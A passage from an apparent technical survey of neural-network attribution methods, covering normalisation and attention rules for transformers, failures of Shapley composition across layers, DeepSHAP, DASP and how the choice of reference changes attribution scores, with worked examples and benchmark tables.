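yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / r, where r = √(mean of the xⱼ² + ε)

The weights w are fixed, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, then divides by its standard deviation.

Liang and colleagues treat RMSNorm as a product of x and 1/r, and then trace the change in 1/r back to the entries of x. If m is the multiplier arriving from above and v is m with each entry multiplied by wᵢ, the multiplier for x is

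½(1/r⁰ + 1/r)·v − 2x̄·(x̄·v) / [d·r⁰·r·(r⁰ + r)]

where d is the number of entries and x̄ is the average of the two vectors. The first term covers the direct effect of x, and the second covers its effect through r.

Suppose x goes from (1, 1) to (7, 1), with both weights equal to 1 and ε negligible. Then r goes from 1 to 5, and y goes from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The rule gives x₁ credit for both changes in y, 0.4 for y₁ and −0.8 for y₂. A method that holds r at 5 would instead give x₁ a score of 6/5 = 1.2 for y₁, three times the actual change, and 0 for y₂, although x₁ caused y₂ to fall by 80%.

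For LayerNorm, Kakati and Puhan use the same reasoning with an extra step for subtracting the mean. Without that step, their rule is identical to the one for RMSNorm. Captum has no rule for PyTorch's LayerNorm layer, so it uses the ordinary gradient. But if a programmer writes RMSNorm as a square, a mean, a reciprocal square root and a product, Captum's rules for these steps combine into exactly the formula above.

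### Holding the weights constant

Most work on transformers uses LRP, which has no explicit reference. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach that later work followed. They wanted the scores to add up to the output and found that gradient × input fails in two places.

The first is attention. The values alone account for the whole output, but gradient × input also credits the query and the key. Ali and colleagues trace the excess to the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the layer averages. In the example above, the covariance is 1.68 and is counted twice, once through the query and once through the key, so the attributions total 12.41 when the output is 9.05.

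The second is LayerNorm, where almost all the credit is lost. Multiplying the centred input by a constant barely changes the output, so the slope in that direction is close to zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of credit remaining is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the input. If ε is 1% of the variance, about 1% of the credit remains, and ε is usually much smaller.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants, which makes both layers linear. Implementing this only requires blocking gradients through these two quantities, then running gradient × input. They justify the approach partly by the earlier success of signal-take-all in LSTMs. They report better results than existing methods on most of their tasks, which covered text, images and molecules.

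But if the attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys get no credit. A token can then get credit only for the content it supplies, not for directing attention to other content. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The question is about "the author of the play", and those words determine which name the model should pick.

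Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that stopping credit at the softmax avoids the problem instead of solving it. They split the credit equally at both attention products, half to the weights and half to the values, then half to the query and half to the key. For the softmax between them they use

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ R(pⱼ))

where R is relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this is simply gradient × input.

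Achtibat and colleagues accept that the softmax rule doesn't conserve credit. They argue that some of the output belongs to a built-in bias rather than to any logit, because each of the N probabilities is still 1/N when all the logits are zero. At logits of (2, 0), the rule passes 0.21 of the first probability's 0.881 back to the logits. Of the remaining 0.671, their argument accounts for 0.5, the probability when both logits are zero. The other 0.171 is error from using a local slope. For matrix products and RMSNorm, where a zero input gives a zero output, they agree with Ali and colleagues that the bias should get no credit.

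The table applies these methods to the attention example:

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Key 1 | Query | Total | Amount to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.81 | 0.24 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 12.41 | 9.05 |
| Constant weights | 8.81 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| AttnLRP | 4.40 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 5.36 | 9.05 |
| DeltaTrace | 4.14 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 6.05 | 6.05 |

DeltaTrace gives the second value no credit because it didn't change. As with gated products, halving implies a reference of zero, but no input could produce that reference because softmax weights always sum to 1.

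The evidence on whether to pass credit through the softmax is mixed. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP, which does so, outperformed other methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP, and the alternative of treating attention weights as constants, with the effect of removing one input at a time, using BERT on two sets of film reviews. Constant weights matched removal better, especially in the middle and late layers, though AttnLRP's rules sometimes helped in the early ones. AttnLRP still did better on tests that insert or delete many inputs. Removing one input at a time is also a questionable standard because it handles min and max badly.

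You et al. suggest two reasons for the softmax errors. First, when the logits are all equal, the weights reflect a default rather than evidence, but the rule still spreads credit over them. Second, when the logits are large but similar, the local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing an input. With two logits of 10, AttnLRP's rule attributes 2.5 of the first probability to the first logit and −2.5 to the second, as DeltaTrace does with a zero reference. Resetting the first logit to zero would lower that probability by only 0.5.

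They also show that the attributions from repeated halving, like those from repeated use of the two-factor product rule, depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first attributes 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors in order, while computing 3 × 4 first attributes 12, 6 and 6.

### Constants in a comparison of two prompts

*RelP* treats attention weights and the normaliser as constants and halves the gradient at gated products. It then multiplies the resulting gradients by each component's difference between the two prompts.

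The main test used sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where the model should continue with A. Each was paired with a prompt that swaps the two names. Over 100 such pairs, *RelP* compared its estimates with the effects of actually swapping the values. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, against 0.006 for the plain gradient. The paper cites earlier work that attributes much of the plain gradient's failure to LayerNorm. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement, *RelP* used a single backward pass to find groups of components about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

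The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Holding the weights constant also leaves out the effect of any difference in attention between the two prompts. In the earlier example, the constant weight of 0.881 accounts for 5.28 of the 6.05 rise. If the values had been 10 and 2 in both runs, the output would still have risen from 6 to 9.05, but constant weights would have explained none of the rise. The large correlation shows that this omission matters less than the errors of the plain gradient, at least on that task.

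Newer work still often holds parts of these layers constant. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, holds both the attention weights and the normaliser's divisor constant, and its program stops if it finds a normalisation layer it failed to modify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also holds both constant when it compares pairs of prompts. *Playing the Network Backward* found that letting the full gradient through attention lowered its score for locating objects from 0.711 to 0.624. This result is evidence against the ordinary gradient, but little evidence for or against a rule based on finite changes.

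*LIG* (2026) avoids special rules by applying integrated gradients inside each layer. It computes how much each input token contributes to each attention head and how much each head contributes to the layer's output, scales each set of contributions to sum to 1, and multiplies the two sets. The result only approximates integrated gradients for the whole layer.

*Revisiting LRP* points out a different gap, which is that existing LRP rules leave out the credit that reaches the positional encodings, the information a transformer needs about token order. As a result, the token scores don't add up to the model's output. A method that compares two runs avoids this if the encodings are added to the inputs and the tokens keep their positions, because the encodings are then the same in both runs.

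### How DeltaTrace performs

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In six tasks, the model must retrieve facts hidden in a long text, either the values for 2, 4 or 8 different keys or 2, 4 or 8 values for one key. In four others, it must follow a chain of variable assignments. The remaining three are MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

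On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace was compared with six other methods, including AttnLRP and FlashTrace, which repeatedly traces a long response back to its sources. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring tokens with the end-of-sequence token in 20 steps and measures how quickly the response's log-probability falls. A lower score means a faster fall. The recovery test measures how much of the known evidence is among the highest-scoring tokens when these are limited to between 10% and 30% of the text.

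| Task (Qwen3-8B) | Deletion: DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Recovery: DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 67% | 46% | 21% |
| 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.377 | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| 8 values of one key | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.285 | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Variable chain, 10 steps | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.155 | 85% | 75% | 88% |
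| MATH | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.368 | – | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of the 13 tasks and lost to FlashTrace on all three tasks with several keys. On a second deletion measure, which also accounts for how well the sizes of the attribution scores match the fall caused by deletion, DeltaTrace did best on 11 tasks, losing on those with 4 and 8 keys. DeltaTrace recovered the most evidence on all ten retrieval and variable tasks. It lost to AttnLRP on HotpotQA by one example out of 48.

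On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, DeltaTrace was compared only with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on 9 tasks, but it lost again on the three tasks with several keys and narrowly on the longest variable chain. By the second measure, it won on 12 tasks and lost on the task with 8 keys. It also recovered more evidence on every task with a recovery score. On HotpotQA, it recovered all the supporting facts in 96% of the examples, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

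On the tasks with several keys, DeltaTrace finds more of the annotated evidence, yet deleting its top tokens hurts the response less. Liang and colleagues don't explain this. With 8 keys, no method recovers even 15% of the evidence within the budget, so the recovery scores there may not mean much.

The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace, because it replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. The experiments compare complete methods, and none of them runs DeltaTrace with the attention weights or the normaliser held constant, so the results don't show how much the finite rules for softmax and RMSNorm contributed. These rules seem practical to run. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and 18.8 GB of memory, against 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace.

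## How local rules combine across a network

The chain rule for multipliers combines the local rules for each unit into scores for the network's inputs. It keeps the total correct at every layer, but it doesn't preserve the local rules' other properties. For example, even if every unit's rule gives exact Shapley values for that unit, the resulting scores may not be the Shapley values of the whole network.

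The same goes for path averages. Take y = x₁²·x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, computed by a squaring unit followed by a product. The squaring unit has only one input, which gets all of that unit's credit. At the product, the symmetric rule agrees with both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Chaining the two rules gives each input ½. This is the Shapley value of the whole function, but integrated gradients gives x₁ ⅔ and x₂ ⅓. The local rules use only the endpoints of x₁², which match those of x₂. Integrated gradients also depends on the values in between, and halfway along the line x₁² is ¼ while x₂ is ½.

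### A minimum of three inputs

For the Shapley value, the simplest failure is t = min(min(a, b), c), with a reference of zeros and an actual input of (5, 4, 3). The symmetric two-input rule is exact at each minimum:

1. The inner minimum, m, rises from 0 to 4, so a and b contribute 2 each to it.
2. The outer minimum rises from 0 to 3, so m and c contribute 1.5 each.
3. The multiplier of m is 1.5/4 = 0.375, so a and b each get 0.375 × 2 = 0.75.

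The exact Shapley values are equal shares of 1 each, because every input is equally likely to switch last.

| Rule and grouping | a = 5 | b = 4 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric rule, min(min(a, b), c) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Symmetric rule, min(min(a, c), b) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Symmetric rule, min(a, min(b, c)) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rescale, any of these groupings | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

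The outer rule treats m as a single player, so in effect a and b switch one right after the other. This excludes two of the six possible orders, those in which c switches between a and b. In the remaining four, c comes last twice, and a and b come last once each.

Longer chains make this worse. If a program nests ten inputs one at a time, the outermost input gets half of the minimum and the two innermost get 1/512 each, when every share should be a tenth. But if it pairs eight inputs as in a knockout tournament, each gets an eighth.

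Averaging the three groupings in the table gives the exact Shapley values, as Kakati and Puhan proved for products of three factors. But averaging isn't exact for every function. For the maximum of 2, 3 and 6, the three groupings average to 0.75, 1.25 and 4, while the Shapley values are 0.67, 1.17 and 4.17.

RevealCancel also gives (0.75, 0.75, 1.5) if the network computes each minimum using a ReLU and holds m in a separate linear unit. Because that unit is linear, removing it and feeding the two terms it adds, a and −ReLU(a − b), directly into the next layer doesn't change any ReLU's total input or output. But the second ReLU then receives three terms, +5, −1 and −3, instead of +4 and −3, and RevealCancel's scores change to (0.5, 1, 1.5).

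### Two networks for one function

Sundararajan and colleagues use the following pair of networks to prove that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

When x₁ is at least 1, the two expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are zero. With reference (0, 0) and actual input (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives:

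| Step | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 0 to 3, multiplier 1 | 0 to 2, multiplier ⅔ |
| Second hidden unit | 0 to 1, multiplier 1 | 0 to 1, multiplier 1 |
| Total of the outer ReLU | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | ½ | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs sum to 1, the increase in the output. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give 1.5 and −0.5 when applied to the function itself.

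In f, the outer ReLU applies the threshold, so Rescale halves the effects of both inputs. In g, the threshold applies only to x₁, before x₂ enters. A higher threshold widens the gap between the two networks' scores. With a threshold of 10 instead of 1 and an input of (12, 1), the scores are 1.09 and −0.09 for f but 2 and −1 for g, an elevenfold difference for x₂. The Shapley values are still 1.5 and −0.5, so Rescale no longer matches them for either network.

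RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both of the original networks, so this counterexample doesn't show it failing, although the merged linear step above does. Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation also fails, but that must depend on the variant. The ε version described earlier equals gradient × input on ReLU networks, and it gives 3 and −1 for both f and g.

### Three ways to code a minimum

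Software can produce the same discrepancy with a single line of code. Here are the scores that the rules in Captum's current code produce for min(5, 3) with a reference of zeros:

| How the program computes the minimum | Rule applied | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in minimum of two values | Symmetric | 1.5, 1.5 |
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | Rescale | 0, 3 |
| Negate an array, take its maximum, negate again | Cross-maximum | 3, 0 or 0, 3 |

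The result in the third row depends on how PyTorch breaks a tie. The maximum of the negated values falls from 0 to −3, and when the maximum falls, the cross-maximum rule credits the position that held the maximum on the reference. Both values are 0 there, so the credit goes to whichever position PyTorch returns. That can be the position of the 5, which is not the bottleneck and gets no credit from integrated gradients.

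### Should the internal computation matter?

One possible defence of DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network computes its output, not just on which function it computes. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and someone studying how a network works may want scores that show the difference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn see this dependence as a defect, because the scores may then reflect the architecture as well as the inputs.

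The defence is most plausible for the nested minimum. If a and b are two readings from one instrument and c comes from another, the grouping is meaningful, and giving half of the credit to each instrument is reasonable. But if a programmer chose the grouping for convenience, or training happened to produce it, there is no reason for c to receive more credit than a.

It is weaker for f and g. Suppose someone resets the hidden units to their reference values and watches the output. In both networks, the output is 2 with only the first hidden unit active, 0 with only the second, and 1 with both. The hidden units therefore play the same roles in f and g, as far as this test can show. The networks differ only under partial changes. For example, cutting the first hidden unit's value by a fifth leaves an output of 0.4 in f and 0.6 in g. An explanation of the hidden units could reasonably mention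 this difference, but it is hard to see why it should double the score of x₂.

The defence fails in the remaining cases. Merging two linear steps changes RevealCancel's scores, even though every ReLU's total input and output stay the same. The scores for min(5, 3) differ, (1.5, 1.5) versus (0, 3), because the software applies different rules, not because the two programs treat the inputs differently. Using RevealCancel on the ReLU version would restore (1.5, 1.5).

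If scores reflected the route, the credit assigned to a part of the network should predict what happens when that part changes. Kakati and Puhan tested this on VMamba by resetting one mechanism at a time to its reference values and measuring the drop in the predicted class's logit. Across three kinds of reference, the rank correlation between credit and drop was 0.29 to 0.39 for the new content entering the memory, and slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.03) for the memory carried between steps. With noise images as references, the carried memory received 30% of the total credit on average, but resetting it throughout the network raised the logit by 29% of the change being explained.

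A coding error is unlikely to be the cause, because credit and effect agreed to within 0.14% when the reference was very close to the input. Resetting one mechanism at a time is an imperfect standard, for the same reasons that removing one input at a time fails on min and max. Still, these results give little support for treating internal credit as a measure of what each part does.

### DeepSHAP

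Lundberg and Lee first described DeepLIFT as an approximation to Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), where they observed that its scores are the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. In 2017, they turned this observation into a method, Deep SHAP, now usually written DeepSHAP.

Its target is the alternative to Baseline Shapley mentioned earlier, which handles missing features by averaging the model's output given the present ones. Computing this for a deep network is impractical, so DeepSHAP relies on three simplifying assumptions:

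1. *Independent features.* The missing features can take their usual range of values, whatever the present ones are.
2. *A linear model, for averaging.* The average output equals the output at the average input, so one reference, the mean input, can stand in for the whole range.
3. *Linear composition.* Shapley values for each component, divided by that component's difference from reference, combine through DeepLIFT's chain rule.

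The second assumption can fail even with one feature. Let y = x², where x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output always equals its average, 1, so x should score 0. But the mean input is 0, where y = 0, so using the mean input as the reference gives x a score of 1.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) drop this assumption in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They prove that, when features are treated as independent, the Shapley values for a set of references are the average of the Shapley values for the individual references. In the example, the references −1 and 1 both give x a score of 0. DeepSHAP should therefore run once per reference and average the scores, instead of averaging the references first. The third assumption remains, so each run still has the nested-minimum problem.

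The method also extends to chains of different models. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score that another company computes from its own data. The bank calculates how much the score contributed to its decision and sends that number to the company. The company divides the number by the score's difference from reference, then multiplies the result by each feature's contribution to the score. Neither has to reveal its model, but they must use the same references. Each stage can use any complete attribution method, and an induction like the one for DeepLIFT shows that the contributions still add up to the final output's difference from reference.

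Chen and colleagues tried this on applications for home-equity loans. They trained simulated fraud and credit models and fed their scores into a bank model that predicted whether the applicant would repay. Explaining the bank model alone could show only that the two scores mattered. Passing the attributions back through the fraud and credit models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed payments.

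Nesting one minimum inside another can skew the credit each input gets. If the bank requires the lowest of three ratings to be high, and another company passes on only the lower of two of them, the third rating gets twice the credit of either of the others. An applicant would see a difference in credit that depends only on who holds the data.

Another weakness is that when an intermediate score doesn't change, the method sets the ratio to zero, so the features behind the score get no credit, even if two of them had large effects that cancelled. Chen and colleagues prove that their method gives exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear, but acknowledge that it is not implementation invariant in general. They recommend it for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating, and suggest that high-stakes decisions may call for interpretable models or for axiomatic methods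 run to completion.

### More players per unit

Chen and colleagues describe Rescale and RevealCancel as *K-partition* rules. Such a rule sorts a unit's inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's credit among its members in proportion to their terms. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) states that Rescale explains only the nonlinearity exactly, while RevealCancel explains the nonlinearity together with a partition of the sum that feeds it.

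Using more groups brings a unit's split closer to its exact Shapley values, but each added group doubles the number of combinations to evaluate. Three groups would be enough to correct RevealCancel's error on ReLU(a + b − c), where it pooled a and b.

They don't help with errors between layers. In the nested minimum, each ReLU has only two terms, so RevealCancel is already exact at every unit. In the version with the merged linear step, the second ReLU has three terms, but treating them as three separate players still gives (0.5, 1, 1.5).

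### Estimating the network's own Shapley values

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values in general. Instead of passing credit backward, their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), estimates how the whole network responds to random sets of inputs.

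An input's Shapley value is its expected effect when it joins a random set of k other inputs, averaged over every k from 0 to N − 1. DASP estimates each expected effect as follows:

1. It describes all the sets of size k at once. A first-layer unit adds up many terms, some present and some absent, so its total roughly follows a normal distribution. A formula gives the mean and variance.
2. It passes means and variances forward through the network. The variance matters because a ReLU whose total averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, has an average output of about 0.4, although ReLU(0) = 0.
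3. It does this with and without the input in question. The difference between the two average outputs is the expected effect.

DASP does not divide an intermediate value's credit, so how a minimum is grouped no longer determines the split. But it introduces error by treating sums as normally distributed, which is inaccurate for sums of only two or three terms, and by treating the units in a layer as independent even though they share inputs. Different networks that compute the same function can therefore still give different estimates.

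The number of network evaluations grows as N², or as K·N if the program tries only K set sizes. Each evaluation takes about twice the usual computation because it carries variances as well as means. A digit image of 784 pixels with ten set sizes needs on the order of 7,840 of these evaluations, while Rescale needs three passes in all.

Ancona and colleagues checked DASP's estimates against exact Shapley values on a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Computing the exact values took 2¹⁸, or 262,144, evaluations for each of the 100 test cases. DASP came closer to these values than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal, even with few set sizes. Random sampling became more accurate than DASP only after many more evaluations.

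They repeated the comparison on the simulated DNA task from the DeepLIFT paper, using about 800,000 rounds of sampling per sequence as the standard. Among the backward methods, using Rescale on the convolutions and RevealCancel on the dense layer came closest to that standard, and only DASP and sampling did better. This supports using RevealCancel as a fast approximation, but not as an exact method.

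Their case for using the Shapley value as the standard is weaker. They state that it is the only method satisfying completeness, dummy, symmetry, linearity and continuity, but the variant that splits each input's change into two steps also satisfies all five, and it gave different scores for min(3, 5).

A more drastic option is to design the network so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. If a model adds up small functions, its Shapley values are the sums of those functions' Shapley values. A model with 100 inputs arranged in 50 pairs then needs four evaluations per pair, or 200 in all, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But it can't represent interactions between pairs, and stacking several such layers brings back the composition problem.

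*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) builds approximate Shapley values into the network itself, so one forward pass produces them. Training can then also steer the explanations towards what people already know about the task. The method doesn't help explain existing networks.

| Approach | Main restriction or assumption | Cost with N inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Credit composes linearly across layers | One DeepLIFT run per reference |
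| Networks with built-in explanations | The network must have a special design | One forward pass |
| L-Shapley and C-Shapley | The data have a simple local dependence structure | Grows in proportion to N |
| DASP | Totals are normal and units independent | N² evaluations, or K·N |
| Random sampling | None, but the scores vary between runs | Often thousands of evaluations |
| Exact calculation | None | 2ᴺ evaluations, feasible up to about 20–25 inputs |

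*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 such algorithms and describes a similar main trade-off. Methods that work on any model give random estimates, while methods for one type of model are much faster but depend on its structure.

### How the rules divide joint effects

These differences are easier to see in a Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of the changes in its inputs. Terms that contain one input are that input's independent effect, and terms that contain several are joint effects. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), Deng, Zou and colleagues show that the scores of fourteen methods are weighted sums of these effects, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights.

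The earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a reference of zeros, shows how this works:

| Term | Value | x₁'s part: Rescale and integrated gradients | x₁'s part: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

Integrated gradients divides a joint effect in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of the term with x₁²x₂. The Shapley value divides it equally among the inputs involved. Removing one input at a time gives the whole joint effect to each input, so the attributions total 306. Gradient × input counts every term here three times because each has degree three, so its attributions total 648.

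RevealCancel uses two of these conventions. At (5, 1), both inputs increase the sum, so it divides their joint effects according to the exponents, as Rescale does. At (5, −1), one input increases the sum and the other decreases it, so RevealCancel divides the joint effects equally. The resulting attributions are 95 and −31, compared with 80 and −16 under Rescale.

A second layer changes the weights again. Take y = (u + v·w)², where the network multiplies v by w, adds u and squares the sum. With a reference of zeros, the expansion is

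y = u² + 2uvw + v²w²

The middle term is a joint effect of all three inputs, each with exponent 1, so both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give each input a third of it. The local rules apply their weights to hidden values instead. The squaring unit has only two inputs, u and the product vw, so u gets half of the middle term, and v and w share the other half. If the network computed the three terms of the expansion in separate units, with the three-factor rule for the middle one, each input would get a third of the middle term.

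A Taylor series is less useful for networks with kinks. At x = 0, every derivative of ReLU(x − 10) is zero, so the series around that reference stays flat and misses the rise above x = 10. For Shapley values, the unanimity games from the uniqueness proof can replace the series, because they require only the function's values at the corners. The minimum of (5, 4, 3) is then a single joint effect of size 3 among all three inputs, and the nested rule divides it into a quarter, a quarter and a half, the same shares as for 2uvw.

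## What the choice of reference changes

Most of the splits so far used a reference of zeros. With a different reference, the same rule applied to the same input splits a different change in output. For min(3, 5), the rule splits an increase from 0 to 3 if the reference is (0, 0), and a decrease from 10 to 3 if it is (10, 10).

| Reference | Change in output | Shapley value: x₁, x₂ | Integrated gradients: x₁, x₂ |
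|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0 |
| (10, 10) | −7 | −4.5, −2.5 | −7, 0 |
| (0, 10) | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| (10, 0) | 3 | −1, 4 | −1.17, 4.17 |

In the second row, switching x₁ first lowers the minimum from 10 to 3, and switching x₂ then has no effect. In the other order, switching x₂ lowers the minimum from 10 to 5, and switching x₁ then lowers it to 3. So x₁ gets the average of −7 and −2, and x₂ gets the average of 0 and −5.

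From below, the minimum can't rise until both inputs have risen. From above, either input can pull it down alone, just as either input can push up a maximum from below. The two cases are the same calculation turned upside down:

min(x₁, x₂) = 10 − max(10 − x₁, 10 − x₂)

The inputs fall by 7 and 5. For a maximum of 7 and 5 with a zero reference, the airport formula splits the first 5 equally and gives the last 2 to the larger input, for scores of 4.5 and 2.5. Reversing the signs gives the scores in the table. Similarly, a maximum with a reference above the inputs behaves like a minimum with a reference below them, so max(3, 5) with a reference of (10, 10) gives each input −2.5.

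Three of the four references give an output of 0, so the total to divide is 3 for each, yet the Shapley value of x₂ ranges from 0 to 4. A completeness check can't distinguish them. The reference also determines whether the choice of rule matters. With the reference (0, 10), x₁ is the smaller input in every combination, so the two methods agree.

### One prediction, four questions

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on simulated maps of yearly temperature. From one map, the network estimates the global average temperature with natural year-to-year variation removed. Its output for the 2022 map was 15.4 °C, and they explained this number against four references.

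| Reference | Output for the reference | Total to divide | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

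The first row explains why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and the second explains global warming since the nineteenth century. Someone who wanted the second explanation but used zeros as the reference would have overlooked the Himalayas.

For each reference, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, probably because the network is close to linear. For a linear model, both methods reduce to the Linear rule, so only the choice of reference affects the attributions. Mamalakis and his co-authors also warn against comparing methods that use different references. Gradient × input and standard LRP have a built-in reference of zero, so their maps can differ from another method's simply because that method uses a different reference.

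### The references in use

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" As a rule of thumb, the documentation for DeepLIFT's code suggests keeping the properties that don't matter to the question and scrambling the ones that do. It also describes the best choice of reference as an open problem.

**Zeros** are the usual default. Ancona and colleagues justify this by saying that an all-zero input is roughly neutral, because network outputs for it are often near zero. But zero can also be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A patient with a level of 0 would be dying, but that input scores 0 because it equals the reference. For the same reason, a black reference image gives no credit to the black parts of a killer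 whale. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data was prepared. If each colour channel has its average subtracted, an all-zero image is uniformly the average colour, not black.

**Blurred images** keep the broad colours of a photograph and remove its detail. Using one as the reference shifts attribution towards edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred. In DeepLIFT's documentation, a blurred reference highlighted the outlines of objects in a set of small photographs, while a black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also using colour.

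**Noise** avoids favouring one colour, although some random pixels will match the input and score close to zero. For recordings of brain activity, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) tests both zeros, which represent no signal, and noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The noise keeps the general strength of a recording but breaks up its patterns over time.

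**DNA models** have two common references. One assigns every position the background frequencies of the four letters, as in the DeepLIFT experiment described earlier and, more recently, *EssTFNet*, a model that predicts essential genes. The other is a shuffled copy of the sequence. *UniChrom*, a model of contacts between stretches of DNA, uses shuffles that preserve how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. Shuffling this way breaks up motifs but keeps the composition, including the share of G and C.

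The choice of reference affects what the scores can show. Suppose a network's output depends only on the share of G and C in a DNA sequence. Shuffling the sequence doesn't change that share, so every shuffled copy gives the same output as the original, and the difference to divide among the inputs is zero. If the reference were background frequencies instead, the difference would show whether the sequence has an unusual share of G and C.

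**Language models** need a reference that represents a missing word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers vectors of zeros, padding tokens (which fill up short texts) and mask tokens (which hide words during training). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for the mask token in a model trained to restore masked text, because such a model has learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position". Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token, and they have not learned to treat zeros or padding as missing text. DeltaTrace uses the end-of-sequence token, which these models have seen in training, but that token has its own meaning, and a prompt with many of them in the middle is unusual.

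A reference often works best when it changes only part of the prompt. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's words with padding and the picture with a black image, but keeps the chat template's formatting tokens. These tokens are the same in both runs, so they get no attribution at the input.

### Averaging scores or averaging references

Instead of choosing one reference, a researcher can average the scores from many, as DeepSHAP does, or average the references first. The example of min(3, 5) shows how far apart the results can be:

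| Shapley values for min(3, 5) | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 10) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reference (10, 0) | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average of these scores | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Averaged reference, (5, 5) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

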